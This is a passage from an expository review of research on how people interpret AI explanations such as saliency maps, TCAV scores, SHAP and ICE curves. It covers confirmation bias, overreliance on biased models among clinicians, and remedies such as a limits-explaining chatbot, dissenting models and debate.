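The paper's explanation is satisficing, settling for the first answer that seems good enough, and the short times fit this well. But three of the four groups with tools answered almost exactly as if they had picked options at random, so guessing explains most of the pattern, as it did with the captioned images. These groups chose the tempting answers hardly more often than chance would predict, so there is little sign that either the charts or their beliefs about income led them to a particular mistake.

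The comparison with the ordinary notebook is imperfect because people in that group could ask for hints, and the hint for at least one question contained the explanation chart that the others saw from the start. On average, they used three of the five hints. Some of their advantage may therefore have come from working on a question before seeing a chart, rather than from not seeing charts.

In exploratory analyses, neither experience with machine learning nor a better understanding of the tools kept people from settling on a conclusion too early. People who were less confident and more sceptical tended to give more accurate answers. In the 2020 survey, by contrast, experience did help people read the charts. The two findings are compatible because someone can read a chart correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the model.

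### Stopping after the first bug

Engineers also have to decide how long to keep searching. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) gave 18 practitioners an interface with several kinds of explanation and asked them to find what was wrong with an image classifier. About two-thirds succeeded, moving between pictures and text in no fixed order, but some stopped looking after one apparent finding.

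Suppose an engineer sees maps that highlight the snow behind several wolves and concludes that the classifier relies on snow. She may be right but miss that it also relies on the photographer's watermark. Stopping there is a failure of search, though it could be a sensible use of limited time. She would show confirmation bias in interpretation if she kept looking and read each new map as more evidence that the classifier relies on snow, even when the map fitted the watermark equally well.

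### A signal that nobody suspects

Stories about explanations exposing a faulty model usually involve a fault that somebody had already thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when nobody has thought of the fault, in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. The faults they studied were spurious signals, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have no real connection to the task, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray.

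The researchers put a tag on the hand X-rays of all the children in one age group and trained networks to estimate bone age. They counted a network as relying on the tag if adding it to other X-rays changed the network's prediction to that age group for more than 85% of them. A network counted as clean only if the figure was below 10%. They repeated this with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and with two other signals, a striped pattern and a blurred background.

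An ideal map for a network that relies on the tag would highlight only the tag. The table shows how similar the actual maps of tagged images are to this ideal, on a scale where identical maps score 1 and unrelated maps score close to 0.

| | Plain derivative | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, network relies on tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
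| Hand X-rays, clean network | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dogs, network relies on tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, clean network | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The maps highlight the tag whether or not the network relies on it. With dogs and the plain derivative, the clean network's maps were slightly closer to the ideal than the faulty network's. Blank areas that both maps share may inflate all of these numbers, but they don't explain the lack of a gap between them.

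Such a map is nearly useless to an engineer who already suspects the network is relying on the tag. She will see the tag highlighted and take this as confirmation, but the map would have looked much the same if she had been wrong. A colleague who trusts the network could look at the highlighted bones in the same X-ray and feel just as supported.

An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may inspect only images without tags, where no map can highlight one. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of faulty and clean networks on untagged hand X-rays. For three methods, the similarity was between 0.35 and 0.39, which they describe elsewhere as weak, so the maps did differ. But an engineer usually has no clean network to compare with hers. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred-background fault, even in images that contained the blur.

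The team also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a model before, so this was not a panel of experts. Without explanations, the median rating for a faulty classifier was 4. With SmoothGrad maps it was 3, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about possible spurious signals. The maps made people more hesitant but didn't lead them to reject the classifier. The only group that rejected it, with a median rating of 2, had received the warning and saw scores from the concept-based method that Kim's team had introduced in the captioned-image paper.

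The warning told people what to look for without giving them a belief about the particular classifier, so this isn't evidence of confirmation bias. It shows that readers' knowledge of possible faults limits what they can learn from an explanation. Medical expertise could help here, since a radiologist who knows that one hospital treats the sickest patients has a reason to ask about that hospital's tag. Adebayo and colleagues note that their results may not extend beyond networks trained on images.

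### Clinicians and biased models

The largest relevant experiment with clinicians is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, which Jabbour and colleagues published in JAMA in 2023. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants online descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each description included symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

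All the clinicians saw some cases without AI, then some with predictions from an ordinary model and some with predictions from a deliberately biased one. One bias was towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. A random half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the X-ray regions each prediction was based on. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
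|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps should have been most useful with the biased model, because they could have shown clinicians that it was relying on the wrong part of the image. They recovered only 2.3 points of the loss (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A modest benefit is therefore possible, but it is very unlikely that the heatmaps recovered the whole loss.

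These clinicians had everything they needed to diagnose the patients themselves, and did so fairly well when they worked alone, but a bad prediction still lowered their accuracy. Accuracy fell about as much without heatmaps, so overreliance on the prediction must have caused most of the drop. Jabbour and colleagues didn't record a clinician's diagnosis of a case before showing the prediction for it, so it is unclear whether the clinicians who went wrong had already been leaning that way. The cases were also written descriptions with no patient at risk, and most hospital generalists have less practice at reading X-rays than radiologists do.

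Explanations can also mislead specialists about images in their own field. Müller cites a 2019 study by Sayres and colleagues in which ten ophthalmologists graded photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. Heatmaps made them more accurate for patients who had the disease and less accurate for those who did not. A heatmap always highlights something, and on a healthy retina it may draw a doctor's attention to a harmless spot. Knowing what early damage looks like may make it easier for an ophthalmologist to see damage in a marked spot.

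### Pathologists whose mistakes the machine shared

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2025), by Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, reports the clinical experiment that comes closest to testing for confirmation bias. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. The first answer gave the researchers a measure of each expert's own view of the same case, which Jabbour's team lacked. When the AI's estimate mirrored an expert's initial mistake, the expert's final answer was more closely aligned with the AI's. The researchers interpret this as a sign that AI can fuel confirmation bias. The association was weaker when experts worked under time pressure.

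That interpretation is plausible, but an expert who ignored the machine and repeated her first estimate would also end up close to the advice whenever the advice was close to that estimate. It is also reasonable for an expert to stand by her answer when a second opinion agrees with it, unless she has reason to think the machine makes the same mistakes she does. The advice was a number, so the result is only indirect evidence of how pathologists read a saliency map.

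An earlier paper from the same group, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), examined the opposite case, where experts started with a correct estimate and the AI was wrong. Experts gave up correct estimates for wrong advice in 7% of cases, although the AI improved their performance overall. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

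## What has been tried against the bias

If a saliency map seems to show that a network relies on captions, a researcher can change the captions and see whether the predictions change. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that researchers should test their impressions in this way. They compare visualisations to a Rorschach test, in which people describe what they see in an inkblot, because researchers can easily find their own biases confirmed in them. They advise researchers to be most sceptical of the visualisations that feel most intuitive.

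### Turning a reading into a prediction

Leavitt and Morcos strengthen a claim in stages, using the example of neurons that respond mainly to one feature, such as curves. Nobody can refute the claim that these neurons are the foundation of how networks function, because it is unclear what would count against it. The claim that such neurons exist is refutable, but they could exist without affecting any prediction. A better claim is that disabling them will lower the network's accuracy. The strongest version is that accuracy will fall most on pictures that contain the feature. This version also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network relies on patterns spread across many neurons. If the rival is right, removing a pattern should do more damage than removing single neurons.

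A researcher can refine a reading of a cab's saliency map in the same stages. "The network pays attention to the caption" is too vague to refute. "The map will highlight the caption in other pictures of cabs" is refutable, but an edge detector would also highlight lettering. A stronger claim is that the network gives the caption more weight than the object, so writing "zebra" under pictures of cabs will change most of its predictions to "zebra". If the object has more weight, most predictions will stay the same. The researcher could decide in advance to try 100 pictures and give up the claim if fewer than 50 predictions change.

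The choice of alteration matters. The table compares three versions of the earlier imaginary network, which adds up points for the object and the caption.

| Picture of a cab captioned "cab" | Object 5, caption 3 | Object 3, caption 5 | Object 0, caption 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Cab | Cab | Cab |
| Cab removed, caption kept | Cab | Cab | Cab |
| Caption removed | Cab | Cab | A guess |
| Caption changed to "zebra" | Cab | Zebra | Zebra |

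A network might give the object more weight than the caption, or it might use both but give the caption more weight. Only the test with a conflicting caption distinguishes these two hypotheses. For a researcher who expects the object to matter more, removing the caption, as Kim and colleagues did, is like the positive tests that Klayman and Ha describe, because it checks only what the favoured hypothesis predicts. Writing down what the other hypothesis predicts as well would show the researcher that both predict the same result when the caption is removed.

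Alterations can also mislead. The training data at 0% noise had no captions that contradicted their pictures, so a network's response to such a caption may be weak evidence of how it handles ordinary pictures. Removing a feature may have no effect because another feature is also sufficient, as with the goldfinch. Leavitt and Morcos give a similar example. Researchers found a single neuron in a language network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, but when others later disabled it, the network could still label sentiment almost as well. The neuron may have been unimportant, or other neurons may have carried the same information.

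A loan officer looking at one explanation on a screen usually can't run such tests, so this remedy mainly suits researchers and engineers. Leavitt and Morcos argue for good practice but don't report an experiment on readers, so their paper doesn't show how many misreadings people would avoid by writing down predictions first.

### Replacing the impression with a score

Kim and colleagues proposed testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) as an alternative to the saliency map. TCAV measures how consistently a human concept influences a class. To find out whether stripes matter to a network's zebra predictions, a user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. The user runs both sets through the network and records the activations, which are the values that one of its layers computes for each picture. A simple classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates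 the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector, v, is the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the striped pictures' activations.

The next step is to measure how sensitive the zebra score is to this direction for a particular picture x:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the list of activations for the picture, and h computes the zebra score from them. The gradient, ∇h, lists the derivative of that score with respect to each activation. S(x) is the sum of each derivative times the matching entry in v. If S(x) is positive, moving the activations slightly towards "striped" would raise the zebra score. A plain saliency map also uses derivatives, but with respect to each pixel.

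The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which the sensitivity is positive:

TCAV = (number of zebra pictures with S(x) > 0) ÷ (number of zebra pictures)

Suppose a layer has only two activations and the vector for stripes is (0.6, 0.8).

| Zebra picture | Derivatives | Sensitivity to stripes |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| B | (1, −0.5) | 0.2 |
| C | (−1, 1) | 0.2 |
| D | (−4, −2) | −4.0 |

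Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. But the average of all four is −0.4, because picture D has a large negative sensitivity. The score measures how often a concept pushes predictions towards a class, not how strongly, although Kim and colleagues note that users could choose a measure that includes strength.

Even a random set of pictures produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures for comparison. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, with a stricter threshold because they are testing two hypotheses. In one layer of an image network, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test, so they discarded it.

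Passing the test mainly shows that a result is consistent, not that the concept is important. If the scores from 500 runs had a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 would be about 4.5 standard errors from 0.5 and would pass easily.

In the captioned-image experiment, the TCAV score for the image of a cucumber rose as the training captions became noisier, which matched the networks' accuracy without captions. But the 50 workers saw only saliency maps, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have drawn better conclusions from TCAV scores. People rejected Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues' faulty dog classifier only when they had both TCAV scores and a warning, which is a small hint that the scores might help.

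People still have to interpret a TCAV score. Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that is more typical of grade 2, and the network often graded these mild cases as 2. A doctor they consulted wanted the network to give the aneurysms less weight. This is a sensible reading, but the researchers report no test of whether the aneurysms caused the errors.

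### What the score depends on

TCAV users choose which concepts to test. If one engineer suspects that a network relies on wheels and another suspects that it relies on captions, each can test their own idea, get a significant score and stop. Both may be right that their concept has some influence, but neither has compared it with the other's. Kim and colleagues offer a relative version that could help. The user trains the boundary to separate striped pictures from dotted and meshed ones, instead of from random pictures. This requires the user to name the rival concepts, and they may leave out an important one.

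The significance test repeats the procedure with new random pictures but doesn't check the choice of concept pictures. Ramaswamy, Sunnie Kim (who led the HIVE studies) and colleagues examined this choice in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023). They used two collections of labelled pictures, ADE20k and Pascal, to explain one network that classified scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields. For each of 32 concepts, they compared the vectors from the two collections by cosine similarity, which is 0 for vectors at right angles.

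The average similarity was below 0.1, with 0.267 for "ceiling" and −0.024 for "rock". The classifiers still recognised the concepts well within their own collections, so a failure to learn them doesn't by itself explain the low similarity. In the zebra example, replacing the vector (0.6, 0.8) with one at right angles to it, (0.8, −0.6), would change the TCAV score from 0.75 to 0.5. Real scores may change by more or less, because Ramaswamy and colleagues compared vectors here, not TCAV scores.

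Ramaswamy and colleagues found similar instability in other concept-based methods. One method explained the class "hockey arena" by a grandstand, a goal, an ice rink and a scoreboard when it used ADE20k, a collection of pictures with concept labels, but by a plaything and a road when it used another collection, Pascal. A second method, which labels single neurons, gave 60 of 123 neurons very different labels depending on the collection. It labelled one neuron "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Two people who had used different collections could therefore disagree about the same network even if each read their own results correctly. The researchers recommend choosing pictures that resemble the ones the network learned from, but few large collections have concept labels.

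Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether 125 people could use explanations that added up weighted concepts. Participants ticked the concepts they saw in a photograph, and the explanation computed a score for each of four classes from their ticks. The researchers used only photographs for which ticking the correct concepts would give the network's answer.

| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example pictures instead |
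|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts in the photograph that people recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Network's answer correctly predicted | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |
| Median seconds per photograph | 17.4 | 27.5 | 46.2 | 11.6 |

If people had ticked every concept correctly, the second row would have shown 100%, so the errors came from people misidentifying concepts. Familiar names such as "cushion" don't guarantee that two readers will see the same concepts in a picture. The results are a reason not to assume that familiar terms make an explanation easy to use, although the explanations in this experiment weren't TCAV scores, which don't require a reader to tick anything.

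Someone can also manipulate the concept pictures deliberately. Brown and Kvinge (2023), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, slightly altered pictures of corgis to raise the corgi concept's TCAV score for the class "honeycomb" without changing the network. Random noise in the concept pictures also shifted TCAV scores, so the scores can shift even without an attacker.

### People who fill in what is missing

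Readers might make fewer mistakes if they knew which questions an explanation can't answer. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, first studied what people do when they need information that an explanation doesn't contain. They interviewed nine people with no formal training in machine learning about a network that scored applications for a higher credit limit. Each participant examined three explanations of one applicant's score of 31, one at a time:

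- SHAP scores showed how much each feature had contributed to the applicant's score.
- A counterfactual explanation showed the smallest set of changes that would produce a better result.
- Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves showed how the score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same.

Participants had to say which features mattered most, whether a feature had helped or hurt the applicant, whether increasing it would raise the score, and what the applicant could change to reach 50. No single explanation gave enough information to answer all four questions. People generally read the information correctly when it was there, but often invented a rule for working it out when it was missing.

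| Explanation | What people inferred without support | People who did so |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores | How increasing a feature would change the score | 4 of 9 |
| Counterfactual | Which features mattered most to the current score | 7 of 9 |
| Counterfactual | Whether a feature had helped or hurt | 4 of 9 |
| ICE curves | Which features mattered most to the current score | 9 of 9 |
| ICE curves | How the same changes would affect other applicants | 9 of 9 |

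One participant reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, so their values must be low and the applicant should increase them. This doesn't follow. Suppose a model gives its best score to people with three loans and takes off one point for having none or six. SHAP could show the same negative contribution for an applicant with no loans and an applicant with six, although the first would do better with more loans and the second with fewer. Given the same contribution of −1, a reader who thinks lenders dislike debt could therefore advise fewer loans, while a reader who thinks they want a record of repayment could advise more.

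Xuan and colleagues call such explanations leaky, because readers need to know details the explanation does not show to judge what it supports. The interview may have encouraged some of the invention, since asking which three features had the biggest impact implies that the explanation contains the answer. Doherty and colleagues' students similarly had to name an island whether or not they had useful data.

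The researchers then showed participants all three explanations, which together gave enough information to answer every question. People often stuck with an explanation they liked instead of finding the right one for each question. One participant had ranked the features from the ICE curves. The SHAP scores seemed to agree with the ranking, and the participant took this as proof that the method was valid. Another had inferred from a curve that the number of loans helped the applicant, and became more convinced because the counterfactual didn't include that feature. A third couldn't make sense of the SHAP scores and kept using the curves.

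Xuan and colleagues consider this consistent with confirmation bias. They recorded each person's first interpretation before showing further explanations, which many studies of AI explanations don't do. But agreement between two explanations can be a good reason for more confidence, and nine interviews can't show whether people gave it too much weight. The participants were wrong to treat agreement about one applicant as evidence that the shape of a curve measures importance in general.

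A chatbot that answered questions with further explanations didn't reliably correct the mistakes either. After reading the SHAP scores, one participant still believed that the features in the counterfactual must be the important ones. The chatbot hadn't explained why that inference was wrong.

### Telling readers what an explanation can't show

Xuan and colleagues' remedy, the Explanation Navigator, is a chatbot that checks whether the explanation on screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot says why and presents another explanation that can. For example, if someone viewing ICE curves asks which feature matters most, the chatbot explains that a curve shows the effect of changing a feature, not its contribution to the current score, and then shows them SHAP scores. A language model interprets the question and writes the reply, but separate programs compute the explanations.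 The researchers also gave the chatbot a written description of each method's purpose, workings and limits.

The test of the chatbot included 316 people online, half of whom saw SHAP scores and half ICE curves. Within each half, one group saw the explanation with a short note about what it showed, another used a version of the chatbot that only explained the limits, and a third used the full version. The two chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. The explanation gave enough information to answer four of these questions, and the correct response to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation".

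| Correct answers | Explanation only | Limits explained | Limits explained and another explanation shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| SHAP, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE, answerable questions | 76% | 72% | 89% |
| ICE, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Explaining the limits raised accuracy on unanswerable questions by 21.0 percentage points for SHAP and 17.9 for ICE. The full chatbot added another 16.0 points for SHAP and 26.3 for ICE, and all four gains were statistically significant. People who had used the full chatbot still wrongly answered more than a third of these questions.

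The ICE figures for answerable questions are calculated from the paper's overall accuracies of 40.1%, 49.2% and 72.0%. For SHAP, the paper reports overall accuracies of 49.3%, 61.5% and 76.0%, but the separate results in its table imply 44.3%, 61.5% and 71.6%. Both sets of SHAP figures show a large improvement.

Overall accuracy is also a poor guide because someone who answered "cannot tell" every time would have scored 60%, better than either group without a chatbot. With the full version of the chatbot, people's accuracy on the answerable questions rose. Greater caution alone would have lowered it, so they had learned something about what the explanations show. The limits-only version may have made some ICE readers too cautious, since their accuracy on answerable questions was about four points lower than in the group without a chatbot.

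The cause of the improvement is less clear. The chatbot groups spent five or six minutes longer on the study. The chatbot's written descriptions also included common mistakes from the interviews, and the test asked about the same kinds of information, so the chatbot had in effect taught these groups relevant material. No group saw additional explanations without hearing about the limits, so the evidence against simply providing more explanations comes only from the nine interviews.

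The experiment suggests that people want information their explanation doesn't contain even when nobody prompts them with a particular question. A language model classified 77.5% of the questions people typed as ones the explanation on screen couldn't answer. Learning about this gap may make an explanation less satisfying. People who were told only about the limits of SHAP rated it as less detailed than people without a chatbot did, but there was no such drop with the full version of the chatbot.

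Xuan and colleagues tested whether people understood explanations, not what they decided with them. A loan officer who knows that SHAP doesn't show what an applicant should change will avoid giving one kind of bad advice, but may still accept a wrong prediction. The experiment also didn't compare people with opposite expectations, so it can't show whether the chatbot brings their conclusions closer together.

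### The case for the rival answer

Ana and Ben went wrong by checking the barn map only against their own hypotheses. A system could also present the case for the rival answer. Tim Miller (not the Miller of the capital punishment research) proposes something of this kind in a 2023 position paper on what he calls hypothesis-driven decision support. According to *Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023), he argues that such systems should provide support both for and against decisions.

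Showing people evidence for both answers lets them compare the two, but doesn't ensure that they compare them fairly. In the capital punishment experiment, people read evidence on both sides, and each camp still preferred the evidence for its own side. Someone like Ana might likewise find the case for "flagpole" unconvincing because she expects "barn".

Reingold and colleagues tested a related idea, which was to show people an opposing prediction and explanation from a second model. They asked 178 people to judge whether 20 hotel reviews were real or fake, with help from a model that was wrong about eight of them. One group saw only the model's prediction. A second group also saw the words that supported it, highlighted using LIME. A third saw this highlighting along with the second model's opposite prediction and the words supporting that. The fourth saw words for and against the prediction,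 both from the first model.

People who saw the second model's opposing explanation accepted significantly fewer of the first model's wrong predictions than people who saw one supporting explanation. They also accepted fewer than people who saw a single model's highlighting of words for and against its prediction, so mixed evidence alone doesn't explain the effect. But the sentence stating that another model disagreed may have been enough without the second model's highlighting, and no group saw that sentence without it.

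Accuracy did not change significantly, which Reingold and colleagues take as a sign that people weren't merely rejecting more correct predictions. That is true, but they must have rejected some more of them. Each wrong prediction that a person newly rejects gains them one right answer, and each correct one they newly reject loses them one, so if accuracy stays exactly the same, the two numbers are equal. With eight wrong predictions and 12 correct ones, a fall of 15 percentage points in overreliance would then come with a fall of 10 points in the acceptance of correct predictions. The paper doesn't report acceptance of correct predictions separately, and a small change in accuracy could have gone undetected.

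A comparison with 45 people who had no help supports the same conclusion. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement with the model was 0.115. Agreement was 0.34 among people who saw one explanation, but it fell to about the unaided group's level when the second model's case was added. The disagreement seems to have cancelled most of the first model's influence, leaving people to follow their own judgement.

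This did no harm because the model was right on only 60% of these reviews, and people without help were right on 61%. The researchers had chosen reviews on which the two models disagreed. Across all the test reviews, the first model was right on about 87%, so people who ignored it there would miss many correct answers.

The two models disagreed on only 10% of reviews, so Reingold and colleagues also looked for ways to produce a dissenting model when needed. One was to train a new model with the review added to its training data under the opposite label. With 320 training reviews, this reversed the prediction 91% of the time, and the new model was still 84% accurate. But if a system can find a dissenting model for nearly every prediction, right or wrong, dissent is no evidence that a prediction is wrong. Readers would have to judge the highlighted words on their merits, which they already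 found difficult.

### Arguments for both answers

Unlike highlighted words, a written argument can explain why a piece of evidence matters. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether arguments for two opposing answers would help people choose the right one. People wrote the arguments instead of AI systems, which is useful for testing the idea because the writers had read the whole text. The 14 writers read passages of about 5,000 words, mostly science fiction, and argued for either the right or a wrong answer to each question. They had up to 500 characters for each argument and had to support it with one to three quotations.

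The 194 judges had 90 seconds with each passage, too little time to read it properly. They saw the passage alone, the passage with quotations for both answers, or the passage with quotations and arguments. Judges were most accurate with quotations but no arguments, and least accurate with the passage alone. For about half the questions, the wrong answer met both of the researchers' criteria for being tempting. On these, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the passage alone, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments.

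The arguments influenced judges in ways that had little to do with the truth. For every ten extra words in an argument, judges were 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose its answer, although arguments for right answers weren't significantly longer than those for wrong ones. Each additional quotation for an answer also made judges more likely to choose it, by 4.2 points when they saw arguments as well as quotations.

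In a survey afterwards, 51 of 91 judges said they had used the arguments, while 21 said they had mistrusted and ignored them, some from the start and some after being misled. Neither approach made a significant difference to accuracy. A judge who ignores every argument avoids the misleading ones but also loses the good ones, like people who reject correct predictions after seeing a dissenting model.

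Parrish and colleagues caution that their result doesn't rule out other forms of debate. The opposing arguments were written separately, so neither pointed out flaws in the other, and a debate with replies might be more useful. The time limit may also have mattered, although pilot tests with 60, 90 and 120 seconds gave similar results. The experiment tests whether opposing arguments help people find the truth, but not whether they overcome a prior belief, because the judges had no reason to favour either answer before reading.

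The incentives may explain part of the difference from Cohen and colleagues' results on law school questions, where ChatGPT-5's comments on every option made students more accurate. Each of Parrish's writers had to defend a single answer. When a judge chose the answer they had argued for, writers earned 50 cents if it was wrong and 10 cents if it was right, because wrong answers were harder to defend. A system that presents the case for each answer could compare the answers honestly or have two advocates each try to win, and a reader can learn more from the honest comparison.
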